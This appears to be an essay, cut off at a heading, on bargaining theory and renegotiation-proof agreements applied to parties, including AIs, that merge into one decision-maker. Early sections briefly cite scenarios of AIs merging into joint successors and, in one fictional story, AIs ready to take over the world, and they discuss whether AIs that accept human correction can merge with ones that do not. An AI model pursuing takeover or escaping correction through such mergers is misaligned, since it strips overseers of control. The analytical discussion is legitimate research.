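# Renegotiation and time consistency when merged parties keep bargaining

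## Mergers whose founders keep bargaining

Renegotiation means reopening an agreement after the parties have made it, as when firms renegotiate loans or states renegotiate treaties. A rule for reaching agreements is time-consistent if, when the parties apply it again later, it still recommends the rest of the original plan. Renegotiation and time consistency take an unusual form when the parties have merged by pooling their resources in one system that acts for all of them. They no longer deal with each other as independent parties, but they may still disagree about what the system should do and may still have the power to change it.

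The founders are the parties that contribute resources, and the merged system is the single decision-maker they build. Founders may be states, companies, individuals or AIs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives examples ranging from two nations deciding whether to jointly deploy an extremely powerful AI to a couple whose household robot receives conflicting commands. If the founders cannot agree on a policy for a shared machine, each may prefer to have its own, which could lead to an arms race if the founders are states.

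### Building a joint successor

An early statement of the idea is Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008), which starts from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own aims. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without continuing agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (which score how good each outcome is for each AI), then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original would need to verify the new system only once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, and inferred that a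 whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

The weights could reflect each party's strength. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, reproduced in *Values handshakes*, one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they replace themselves with a successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix. A treaty dividing the universe by territory would also avoid the war, but the successor can use each resource for whichever goal it suits better, and a third party would face a single agent instead of two.

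In the forecasting scenario AI 2027, an arms race between the United States and China ends with their two AIs designing a successor, Consensus-1, that replaces both. The scenario treats the design step as impossible with present technology but easy once developers can align a superintelligence to a written specification, since they could then align it to a treaty. Gatlen, responding to the scenario, finds this cooperation implausible because the two AIs are so unequal in power and negotiation between them would involve friction. Inequality alone seems a weak objection. If fighting would harm the stronger side at all, and both sides agree on how a fight would go, both would do better under some lopsided deal than by fighting. Friction is harder to dismiss, because the sides may not agree on how a fight would go, and each gains by overstating its strength.

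### The founders' 100 units

Two founders, A and B, can produce 100 units of value per period through their merged system. Each would get 20 alone. Suppose for now that a founder's utility equals the number of units it receives.

With A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the set of feasible payoffs is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). Each way of dividing the 100 units, including those that leave some idle, is a point in this triangle. The points on its sloping edge are Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither founder can get more without the other getting less. At (40, 40), which lies inside the triangle, 20 units that could have made both founders better off are wasted.

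Efficiency is a weak requirement. The point (100, 0) is efficient, and Critch similarly notes that a machine that serves one party and disregards the other has a Pareto-efficient policy, though one would not expect two nations to agree on it. Founders compare a proposal with the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they would get if the talks failed, which here is (20, 20). Both founders gain only on the part of the edge between (80, 20) and (20, 80), and they have a surplus of 60 units to share.

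A founder's outside option is what it can get by leaving the merger for good. At the founding, the outside option and the disagreement payoff are both 20, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ later because talks can fail without anyone leaving. If the system keeps running last year's 50–50 plan while the founders argue about a new one, the disagreement point is (50, 50), although either founder would still get only 20 by leaving.

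A bargaining rule picks one point from the stretch that both founders would accept. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It maximises the product of the founders' gains over the disagreement point. If A receives x units and B receives the rest, the product is

(x − 20) × (80 − x).

A 60–40 split gives 40 × 20 = 800, and a 50–50 split gives the maximum, 30 × 30 = 900. If A could get 40 alone instead of 20, the product would be (x − 40) × (80 − x), where x is A's share, and the maximum would be at x = 60. As long as the founders can shift units one for one, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so raising A's disagreement payoff by 20 units raises A's share of the merger by 10.

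Because mergers last, the founders must also compare payoffs at different dates. They do this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a unit next period is worth 0.9 now and a unit the period after is worth 0.81. A stream of 50 units per period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500, compared with 200 for a founder that stays alone.

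### What weights can and cannot settle

Dai's successor has weights where the picture above has a point on an edge, and Critch connects the two. A policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities,

w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>,

where neither weight is negative and the two add up to 1. The weight on a founder's utility is its Pareto weight. Suppose that extra units matter less the more a founder already has, so that utility is the logarithm of units received. Then the sum is largest when A's share in percent equals its weight: a weight of 0.6 brings A 60 units, and bargaining over weights amounts to bargaining over shares.

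Weights work much less well when utility equals units. At a weight of 0.6 for A, every unit adds 0.6 to the sum if A receives it and 0.4 if B does, so the system gives A all 100. At equal weights, every full division scores the same, and the system has no reason to choose 50–50 over 100–0. Critch lists as an open problem that the weights may select a whole flat stretch of the edge, parts of which may leave a party worse off than its best alternative to an agreement. The founders then need to give the system further instruction.

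Dai (2008) noticed in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that the trouble could stop a merger altogether. In Dai's example, one AI has utility 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same utility function for staples. They cannot both succeed, but both can fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is slight. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would accept only a merger that gave it close to an even chance of success.

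A lottery at the founding fixes this case. A coin flip decides which goal the successor will permanently pursue. Critch's model allows this, since the machine can draw a random number at the start and choose its entire policy accordingly. But the lottery works only if the loser cannot renegotiate after the flip, because by then the loser has nothing to gain from the merger and a strong reason to try. Founders with different beliefs about the world pose a separate problem, which Critch addresses with weights that shift with the evidence.

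### Fixed weights or a continuing bargain

In a fixed-weight merger, the founders set the weights once and the system maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. In a continuing bargain, the founders or their delegates can keep negotiating the system's policy.

Fixed weights spare founders further talks and let them make promises that others can believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or costly, and calls the commitment credible when others expect the actor to follow through. A jointly built system that nobody can alter would fit that definition well.

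The founder that expects its bargaining position to weaken has the most to gain from such a promise. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an agreement between humans and an AI over two periods. When the parties renegotiate in the second period, they do so under new values for the AI's capability, its independence from humans, its bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict. More bargaining power for the AI shifts the split towards it, so its growing power creates a commitment problem. In the running example, suppose B expects A's fallback to rise from 20 to 40 next period and stay there. If the founders apply the Nash solution again each period, B's share falls from 50 to 40. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lost 10 units per period are worth 90 units today, so B would give up to 90 units to lock in a 50–50 split. A would demand at least that much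 to agree.

One reason to let founders keep bargaining is that the original deal may be flawed. Critch points out that specifying a utility function for a machine is notoriously difficult, and that a founder has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. In a fixed-weight merger, an error or a successful bluff at the founding lasts as long as the system does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly warns that commitments by AI systems in general can rule out recourse when the stakes are high, and can enable extortion and brinkmanship.

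Human founders may also insist on being able to switch the system off. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it functions seemingly cannot merge with an AI that does not, or with one that accepts correction on different terms. If so, people who want to keep control of their AI cannot simply let it enter a fixed-weight merger with one that nobody controls. They would have to negotiate who may correct the successor, and whoever holds that power could use it to reopen the deal.

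Company mergers usually fix some terms and leave the rest open. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another fictional scenario, one AI company absorbs a smaller rival. The rival's shareholders receive 40 percent of the new entity and its chief executive becomes president, which settles the ownership shares but keeps the people who will argue over policy at the company. Later in the story, three AIs divide the resources of space 50–25–25 and design a joint AI to enforce the division. That AI needs special chips that take nearly a year to manufacture, and in the meantime two of the three are ready to return to their earlier plan of taking over the world. Even a merger meant to be permanent can begin under limited commitment, where a party can make a promise but still walk away when its outside option is better.

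Moral philosophy offers a useful model of how continued bargaining could work. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates trade votes, propose compromises and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small minority can then affect the result, so the majority has reason to offer it something. A merged system could use the same procedure, with delegates representing its founders.

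Deciding how often such a parliament should meet is difficult. Suppose founders A and B face two decisions. Getting its way on the first is worth 10 units to A and 2 to B, and getting its way on the second is worth 2 to A and 10 to B. If an even lottery settles each decision separately, each founder expects 6 units. If the delegates bundle the decisions and trade, each founder gets 10. Newberry and Ord accept that deciding matters one at a time can produce a sequence of choices that every theory would rank below some other sequence. Settling everything in one sitting would remove the problem, but they regard a decision of that size as intractable. They recommend convening the parliament for well-defined decisions with real moral stakes, and leave open when it should repeal a policy it has already adopted.

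### Three ways an agreement can fail

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if, whatever has happened, the founders would never all prefer to replace it with another available agreement. Suppose A and B agree on a 50–50 split and add a penalty for secretly diverting resources. If either does so, the system shuts down for five periods, and each founder gets only the 20 per period it can produce alone. Once B has diverted resources, both founders would lose 30 units per period from the shutdown, so both would rather cancel it. If B foresees this, the penalty won't deter B from diverting resources.

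A rule is time-consistent if applying it again later gives the same plan for the remaining periods as applying it at the start. With fallbacks of 20 each, the Nash solution gives a 50–50 split in every period. If A's fallback later rises to 40 and the founders apply the rule again, it gives 60–40 instead of the original 50–50.

An agreement is self-enforcing if no single party ever gains by breaking it or leaving. If founder A receives 50 of the 100 units the founders produce together, A will stay when its outside option is 40, though it may resent its share. A gains by leaving if that option is 60, even though the founders would then produce only 80 units in total.

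A renegotiation-proof plan can fail the other tests because one founder's veto is enough to block a joint rewrite, but it cannot stop a partner from leaving or prevent a bargaining rule from picking a different efficient split. A time-consistent rule may recommend the same poor plan in every period, such as 10 units for each founder with 80 left idle. Both founders would agree to rewrite that plan, and either would abandon it. A self-enforcing plan may rest on a threat that both founders would agree to cancel when the time came to carry it out. It may also keep A in the merger at 50 units when applying the Nash solution afresh would give A 60.

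## One round of bargaining: offers, delay and the option to leave

The Nash solution picks a division of the founders' 100 units without describing how A and B reach it. It also requires a disagreement point, but failed talks can leave the founders in several different positions. To find out which one to use, economists model the talks move by move. In the standard model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers.

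### Taking turns

Suppose founders A and B have 100 units to divide once, and both get nothing until they agree. A proposes a division. If B accepts, they carry it out and the talks end. If B refuses, a period passes and B proposes a division. They keep alternating in this way, with no final round. Past offers are not binding. Both founders have the discount factor d.

If founders could bind themselves to their demands, almost any division could result. Once A had committed itself to refusing anything below 90, B could do no better than take 10. Rubinstein excludes such threats by requiring each founder's plan to serve that founder's interest at every point in the talks, even points the talks never reach. Game theorists call a set of plans that passes this test a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

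Let x be the number of units the proposer gets. A founder that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later and can expect x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore has to offer dx and can keep the rest:

x = 100 − dx, so x = 100 / (1 + d).

At d = 0.9, A gets 100 / 1.9, or about 52.6 units, and B gets about 47.4. B could get 52.6 a period later by refusing, but that is worth only 47.4 today, so B accepts.

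This calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same x. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reproduces a short proof by Shaked and Sutton that this must be true in equilibrium. To apply the proof to the 100 units, let M be the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the least. The other founder never has reason to hold out for more than dM, so the proposer can keep at least 100 − dM. The other founder can also get at least dm by refusing and proposing next, so the proposer never gets more than 100 − dm. Therefore M − m is at most d(M − m), and since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

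The founders agree on the first offer because A knows exactly what B would settle for. Waiting one period would destroy a tenth of the value, and A can keep that tenth by offering B just enough to accept now. The loss from waiting therefore determines what each founder gets, even though they never wait.

A's advantage from going first depends on how long a refusal delays the next offer. If the founders exchange offers so quickly that d is 0.99 per round, the proposer gets 50.3 units. As the time between offers approaches zero, the division approaches 50–50, which is also the Nash solution when both founders get nothing without a deal. If one founder is more patient than the other, the more patient one gets more than half.

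The model assumes two founders who know each other's preferences. Shaked found that when three parties must all consent, any division can be an equilibrium if d is at least one half. There is only one equilibrium if the parties ignore everything that has happened so far, and at d = 0.9 the three shares are then about 37, 33 and 30. But Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find the assumption that parties ignore the past hard to defend, at least for two parties. It would mean that B still expects A to offer an even split after A has demanded 60 in every previous round.

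The split also depends on the form of the delay costs. Suppose A proposes first and each founder loses a fixed number of units per round instead of a fixed fraction of their share. If A loses 1 unit per round and B loses 2, A gets all 100. If A loses 2 and B loses 1, A gets only 1. When the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the founders refuse offers before they settle. The extreme splits make fixed costs a poor guide to a real merger, but the equal-cost case shows that rational founders with full information may not settle promptly.

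### Three ways to be without a deal

Founders who have not agreed may still be talking, may have lost the chance to talk, or may have walked out. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for settling, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. In both models, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes slight, but the disagreement point differs.

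If founders settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is the stalling payoff, what each founder receives while the talks continue. Suppose the merged system stands idle during a dispute and each founder earns 20 units per period from its own projects, so they bargain over only the other 60 units. At d = 0.9 the proposer gets 20 + 60 / 1.9, or about 51.6 units per period. If A's projects bring in 40 instead of 20, and offers follow each other quickly, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

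If founders settle because they fear a breakdown, the disagreement point is what each would get if talks broke down. Suppose that after every refusal there is a 10 percent chance that some outside event, such as a regulator's ban, ends the talks for good. Even perfectly patient founders will then want to settle, and 0.9, the chance that talks survive, replaces the discount factor in the formula. If a breakdown would leave A with 60 units and B with 20, A gets 60 + 20 / 1.9, or about 70.5 units, by proposing first. As the risk per round shrinks, A's share approaches 70.

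Often the parties are both impatient and afraid that the talks will break down. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein work out the case where the parties get nothing during the talks. Each party's disagreement payoff then equals its breakdown payoff times the breakdown rate, divided by the sum of the breakdown and discount rates. Suppose the two rates are equal and a breakdown would give A 40 units and B 20. Their disagreement payoffs are 20 and 10, which leaves 70 of the 100 units to share equally, so A gets 55. A would have received 50 with impatience alone and 60 with fear of breakdown alone.

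An outside option differs from both because a founder has to decide to take it. B can therefore keep A from leaving by making an offer that A prefers, whereas nobody can prevent A from collecting its breakdown payoff once a regulator has stopped the talks.

### Why A gets 60 and not 70

If A's outside option rises from 20 units to 60 while B's stays at 20, the founders still produce 100 together and would produce 80 apart. If they split the 20-unit gain from staying together equally, A gets 60 plus 10, or 70, and B gets 20 plus 10, or 30.

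Alternating offers give a different result. Suppose again that the founders get nothing while they argue, that d is 0.9, and that a founder may leave just after refusing an offer. When B proposes, it must offer A at least 60, or A will leave. B has no reason to offer more, because A cannot gain by refusing 60. A could leave with the same 60, or wait one period and make its own proposal. When A proposes, B can refuse and offer a 60–40 split one period later, so B will accept no less than 0.9 × 40 = 36. A therefore gets 64 as the proposer, but this is worth only 57.6 after a period's wait, so A accepts 60. As the time between offers shrinks, A's share as the proposer also falls toward 60.

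A could announce that it will leave unless it gets 70. B can ignore this and offer 60, because A would get no more than 60 by leaving.

When A's option was 20, it had no effect. A founder that responds to an offer gets 100 × d / (1 + d) without using the option, about 47.4 units at d = 0.9, and would never leave for less. Economists call this the outside-option principle. An option to leave changes the deal only if it is worth more than what its owner would get without it, and the owner then gets exactly the option's value. The table compares A's share under the two rules when B's option is 20 and offers follow each other quickly.

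| A's outside option | A's share if the founders split the gains over their options | A's share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 70 | 75 | 70 |

The row for 40 changes the earlier result that B would give up as many as 90 units to lock in a 50–50 split before A's fallback rises from 20 to 40. That result is correct if A can collect the 40 while it keeps negotiating. If A has to leave the merger to get the 40, B's share stays at 50, so B should give up nothing for the lock-in, and A would gain nothing by spending resources to raise its fallback.

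Wickelgren (2004) argues in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* that legal scholars often overlook the difference. In one example, simplified from an Oklahoma case, a mining company has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the company $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If a court orders the work, both sides gain by agreeing on a payment instead. An equal split of the $22,000 saved would give the farmer $19,000, but Wickelgren argues that the farmer will get $8,000. The company never needs to offer more, because the farmer would gain nothing by insisting on the work and the company spends nothing while the talks continue.

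The company has an advantage because finished work cannot be undone. Wickelgren contrasts this with a contract under which a buyer must keep buying coal every month. If a court enforces that contract, the seller earns its profit while they negotiate and can still sell the buyer a release from the contract next month. The profit is then a stalling payoff, and the right prediction is an equal split of the gains.

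### When the principle fails

The outcome depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, A can leave only after hearing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to keep A. Shaked studied parties who can leave right after the other side refuses their offer, as a trader might by hanging up the phone. A can then present its offer as final. B believes this in only some equilibria, so the model no longer gives a single answer. A merged system that lets a founder withdraw at any moment with one command would be closer to Shaked's version.

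*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a similar case, in which a worker with a better outside offer reopens an existing contract and can quit after any refused proposal. If both sides are patient enough, the new wage can be anything from the outside offer up to the entire net surplus, and the worker sometimes quits. Founders who reopen a merger are in much the same position, so 60 may be the least that A can expect.

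A may also have to bargain for its outside option. Suppose A could merge with a third founder, C, and produce 60 units, but the two would have to negotiate how to divide them. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, analyse this situation as a seller facing two buyers, one of whom values the good more. Their buyers have no alternatives of their own, so the example now omits B's 20. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds and everyone is very patient, A almost certainly settles with B and gets 60, as the principle predicts. If behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, A may get anything from 50 to 100.

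The low shares arise when everyone expects A to return immediately to whichever partner it has just failed to agree with. B then has little fear of losing A to C and can offer less. The high shares arise when B expects that refusing an offer will lead A into long, fruitless talks with C, so B accepts a bad offer to avoid the wait. Abreu and Manea show that two conditions together restore the 60. A failed talk with one partner must not make A far more likely to end up with that partner, and A must not enter talks hoping that they will fail. Both conditions seem reasonable for most negotiations, but a founder that enters talks with C only to alarm B breaks the second.

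Private information can make an outside option harmful to its owner. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the good. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, it is harder for a buyer with a low valuation to gain by delaying, and this can leave the seller worse off than without that option.

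### Laboratory tests

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) observed bargaining among students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. The outside-option principle predicted the students' agreements much better than an equal split of the gains over the outside options did.

That result has more than one explanation. Wickelgren points out that the principle usually divides the units more evenly than an equal split of the gains does. People who like even shares would agree on 50–50 when A's option is 40, as the principle predicts, without considering whether A's threat to leave was credible. Options worth more than half the total provide a better test, because a party with such an option would leave rather than accept an even split.

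*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) tested the theory more broadly, varying the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that talks would end and who moved first, in all combinations. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the parties often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour did shift in the predicted direction where the predictions differed between conditions, so the theory was better at predicting who would gain from a change than how much each party would get.

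Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) tested how people respond to their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they receive if they reach no deal. Subjects had to earn these payoffs. In about a quarter of the cases, one party's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, so that party would have lost by accepting an even split. Some pairs bargained freely, while others made simultaneous demands. Subjects used a strong position less than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich call a recurring puzzle in such experiments.

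So human founders seem unlikely to agree on a share of 70 for A when A can get 60 only by leaving. A share of 60 is a better guess, but B may hold out for more than 40. A could then leave a merger that would have made both better off.

### A founder that can stall but not leave

Suppose A has put its data centres into the merged system and cannot take them back, but can veto any new plan. A buyer outside the merger would pay A the equivalent of 60 units per period for the data centres. This offer does not affect the talks because A cannot accept it. A's share depends on what each founder receives while A vetoes new plans.

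If the system stands idle and neither founder has other income, the stalling payoffs are zero and the founders split the 100 units equally. If the system keeps running last year's 50–50 plan, A already receives 50 and can use its veto only to claim a share of the gain from a new plan. If a better plan would raise output to 120 units, the founders split the additional 20 equally and get 60 each.

A does much better if a dispute hurts B more than it hurts A. Suppose that during a stoppage A can use its data centres for its own projects, which earn 40 units per period, while B earns nothing. Agreement then adds 60 units, which the founders split equally, so A gets 40 + 30 = 70. That is 10 more than A would get if it could not stall but could leave for good with 60. Taking away a founder's right to leave may therefore do little to protect its partners if that founder can still halt the system.

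The figure of 70 is based on fixed payoffs during a stoppage. In practice, A might be able to choose how much damage to do, at some loss to itself, and B might be able to retaliate. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties' actions determine their payoffs in every period without agreement, and showed that the talks can then have several equilibria. Founders could avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what the system will do during a dispute and giving neither party the power to change it alone.

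Some mergers might allow a founder to leave only if its partners consent. Manzini and Mariotti study such joint outside options, which also arise in divorce and inheritance, in *Going alone together*. In the running example, B would get 20 after a separation and about 50 from further talks in which neither founder earns anything until they agree. B would therefore have no reason to let A go, and A could not use the 60 it would get from a separation to demand more than half. A would first have to make consenting worthwhile for B, for instance by offering B part of the 60. But a separation produces only 80 units in total, so A could not leave B with 50 and keep more than 30.

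## When all founders would rather change the plan

When A and B bargain over a single division, talks end once they agree. In a continuing bargain, the founders meet again next period, and by then one of them may have broken the agreement. If no court enforces it, a founder keeps the agreement only because of what its partner will do after a breach. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice every period and can base their actions on everything that has happened so far.

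Many threats that could keep founders honest would hurt both of them if carried out, like the five-period shutdown that A and B would rather cancel. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can still contain such a threat, because subgame perfection rules out only plans that a founder would abandon alone. If restarting the system takes both founders, neither gains by trying alone, but they can talk and agree to restart it together.

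### The cost of a second conversation

Ray (2006), in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses a two-player game, played twice, to illustrate the problem. Suppose founders A and B each choose full, moderate or minimal effort. They get 4 units each if both choose full effort, 3 each if both choose moderate and 1 each if both choose minimal. If one chooses moderate effort while the other chooses full, the founder that chose moderate gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If their choices differ in any other way, both get nothing.

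If the founders can talk only at the start, they can agree on full effort in the first period, then moderate effort in the second if both complied and minimal effort if one did not. A founder who cheats gains 1 unit now and loses 2 units later. Founders with a discount factor of at least 1/2 will therefore comply, and each gets 7 units over the two periods.

If the founders can talk again before the second period, they will overlook a breach and agree on moderate effort, which gives each of them 3 units, rather than minimal effort, which gives each 1. Cheating in the first period would therefore go unpunished, so neither founder will choose full effort then. The best they can do is moderate effort in both periods, for 6 units each. That is 1 unit less than each would get if they could not talk again.

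### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

An exact definition of renegotiation-proofness must specify which other agreements the founders could switch to. The standard definitions come from Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). A plan for a repeated game specifies what each founder does after every possible history, and after each history the rest of the plan gives the founders a pair of payoffs. A subgame-perfect plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these pairs is better for both founders than another. Ray and B. Douglas Bernheim independently proposed the same test in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

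The weak test rests on the idea that founders who find cooperation believable at the start should find it just as believable after a breach, since the past is sunk. They will not carry out one part of their plan if another part would make both better off. History may still decide which of two continuations they follow, provided each founder prefers a different one. If history could not decide this, no threat could survive, and neither could any cooperation that depends on threats.

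A bad plan can easily pass the weak test. If the founders intend to do the same wasteful thing forever, whatever happens, their plan contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore call a plan strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and, after every history, no other plan that passes the weak test would make both founders better off.

### A punishment that the victim wants to keep

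Suppose that in each period A and B can each either put all their computing power into the merged system (cooperate) or secretly divert some of it (defect). The table shows their gains for the period compared with what they get if both defect, with A's gain first. Farrell and Maskin use the same payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
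| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under the simplest threat, both founders cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. A founder that keeps cooperating gets 2 / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor, while one that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if d is 1/3 or more. After a breach, neither founder would cooperate alone, since it would get −1 instead of 0, so the plan is subgame-perfect. But it fails the weak test because both founders would do better by returning to the plan's cooperative phase after a breach. At d = 0.9, each would get 20 instead of 0.

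A shorter and more lopsided punishment works better. If A cheats, A cooperates in the next period while B defects, and after that both cooperate again. If A refuses to cooperate in its punishment period, the punishment starts over in the following period. The same rules apply to B, and if both cheat at once, neither is punished. The value of cooperating forever is V = 2 / (1 − d).

- **Cheating.** A cheater gets 3 now and −1 next period, then cooperation resumes. An honest founder gets 2 in both periods. Honesty is at least as good if 2 + 2d ≥ 3 − d, so d must be at least 1/3.
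- **Accepting the punishment.** An offender that complies gets −1 + dV. If it defects instead, it gets 0 now and faces the same punishment a period later, which is worth d(−1 + dV). Delay helps only if −1 + dV is negative. The offender therefore complies if 2d / (1 − d) ≥ 1, and this again requires d to be at least 1/3.
- **Carrying out the punishment.** The victim gets 3 by defecting and would get only 2 by cooperating. Cooperation resumes next period either way, so the victim defects.
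- **Cancelling it together.** If the founders skip the punishment, the victim gets V. If they go through with it, the victim gets 3 + dV, which is V + 1. The victim will refuse to cancel.

At d = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 to each founder. A punishment leaves the offender with 17 and the victim with 21. Cheating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3, so neither founder cheats. The plan also passes the strong test, because every feasible sequence of actions that gives the offender more than 17 gives the victim less than 21.

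Founders who can renegotiate thus need no more patience here than founders who cannot. No threat is harsher than permanent defection, because a founder can always defect and get at least 0. Sustaining cooperation with that threat also requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. Eric van Damme proved that the two thresholds are the same in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledge that early notes by one of them wrongly claimed that cooperation would not survive renegotiation.

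### When the victim suffers too

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable because the victim earns more during the punishment than from cooperation. Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for patient players. A pair of payoffs passes the weak test if each player can be punished in a way that gives the offender less than its normal payoff, even when it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least its normal payoff. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) gives a counterexample to one step of their proof, along with a corrected proof that the condition is sufficient. The checks above do not depend on this result.

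Two firms that want to share a monopoly profit find this condition harder to meet. Suppose they compete by choosing how much to produce. To punish its rival, a firm has to flood the market, which also lowers its own profit. A firm with a very large share of the monopoly profit would lose too much by punishing and would rather forgive. Farrell and Maskin calculate that each firm must get more than 1/9 of the profit for the agreement to pass the weak test, and more than 1/4 to pass the strong one. If the firms compete on price instead, the weak test requires each to get almost a third.

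No agreement between patient firms that compete on price passes the strong test. A firm can always slightly undercut a known price, so a firm that wants to punish its rival and still earn something has to set its price at random. Random pricing wastes profit, so some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would be better for both firms. This failure may be due more to the definition than to the firms, because the strong test rejects a plan whenever another weakly renegotiation-proof plan would improve on it, even if the firms would not believe in that other plan either.

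In one variant of stone–scissors–paper, renegotiation prevents any cooperation. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but the only payoffs that pass the weak test are the 1/3 each that they get by choosing at random. Whatever one player does, the other can respond and earn at least as much, so they cannot punish one without also hurting the other. But *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that for almost any choice of payoffs in a two-player game, patient players have an efficient plan that passes the weak test, although its punishments may still be wasteful.

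### Rival definitions

Economists have proposed several other definitions, and an agreement can meet one but not another. In the example of two firms that choose quantities, an 80–20 split of the monopoly profit passes the weak test but fails the strong one, and a 95–5 split fails both. But according to Farrell and Maskin's survey of related work, Peter DeMarzo's definition allows even the 95–5 split if the firms are patient enough. DeMarzo assumes that a social norm backs the original agreement, so any player can insist on returning to it at any time. A player will then accept a new deal only if it expects to keep preferring that deal. A merged system that restores the original plan at either founder's request would be close to DeMarzo's case.

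Bernheim and Ray wanted a stronger test that some plan always passes. They accept a set of plans even if other sets improve on it, as long as it also improves on each of those sets, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Such a set always exists, but in the prisoner's dilemma, for some payoffs and intermediate discount factors, it contains only plans in which behaviour cycles. David Pearce drops the weak test and lets the players carry out a punishment that hurts them both, unless they have another system of plans in which even the worst outcome would be better for both. The loss from renegotiation then vanishes as the players become very patient.

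Much of this disagreement is about what founders will believe after a breach. They may carry out a punishment that hurts them too, as Pearce allows, if they think forgiving one breach will destroy the deterrent for good, but they won't if they think they can forgive just this once.

Part of the dispute does not arise in games with a known end, because the players can reason backwards. In the last period, they pick an equilibrium that they cannot both improve on. In the period before, they can use only such equilibria as rewards and punishments, and they again discard any plan that both would reject. Ray uses the example of a lender and a borrower to show that this procedure can make cooperation break down at regular intervals.

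Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty of 11 units. In the last round the lender can safely lend 10, since the borrower then owes 11. The borrower can invest in a good project or a bad one, and the good one earns the borrower 0.55 more per unit. The lender earns the same interest on both and can dictate which one the borrower uses. In the round before the last, the lender can threaten to impose the bad project in the last round, which would cost the borrower 5.5. The borrower will now repay up to 16.5, so the lender can lend 15.

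This threat survives renegotiation because the lender gains nothing by dropping it. But suppose the bad project can absorb only 12 units. Two rounds before the end, the lender would have to threaten to impose the bad project in the next round. Carrying out that threat would mean cutting the next loan from 15 to 12, so the lender would earn less interest. Both sides would therefore cancel the threat, and the safe loan falls back to 10. Over four rounds the loans are 15, 10, 15 and 10, although nobody has misbehaved and the projects have not changed.

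### Fines between founders

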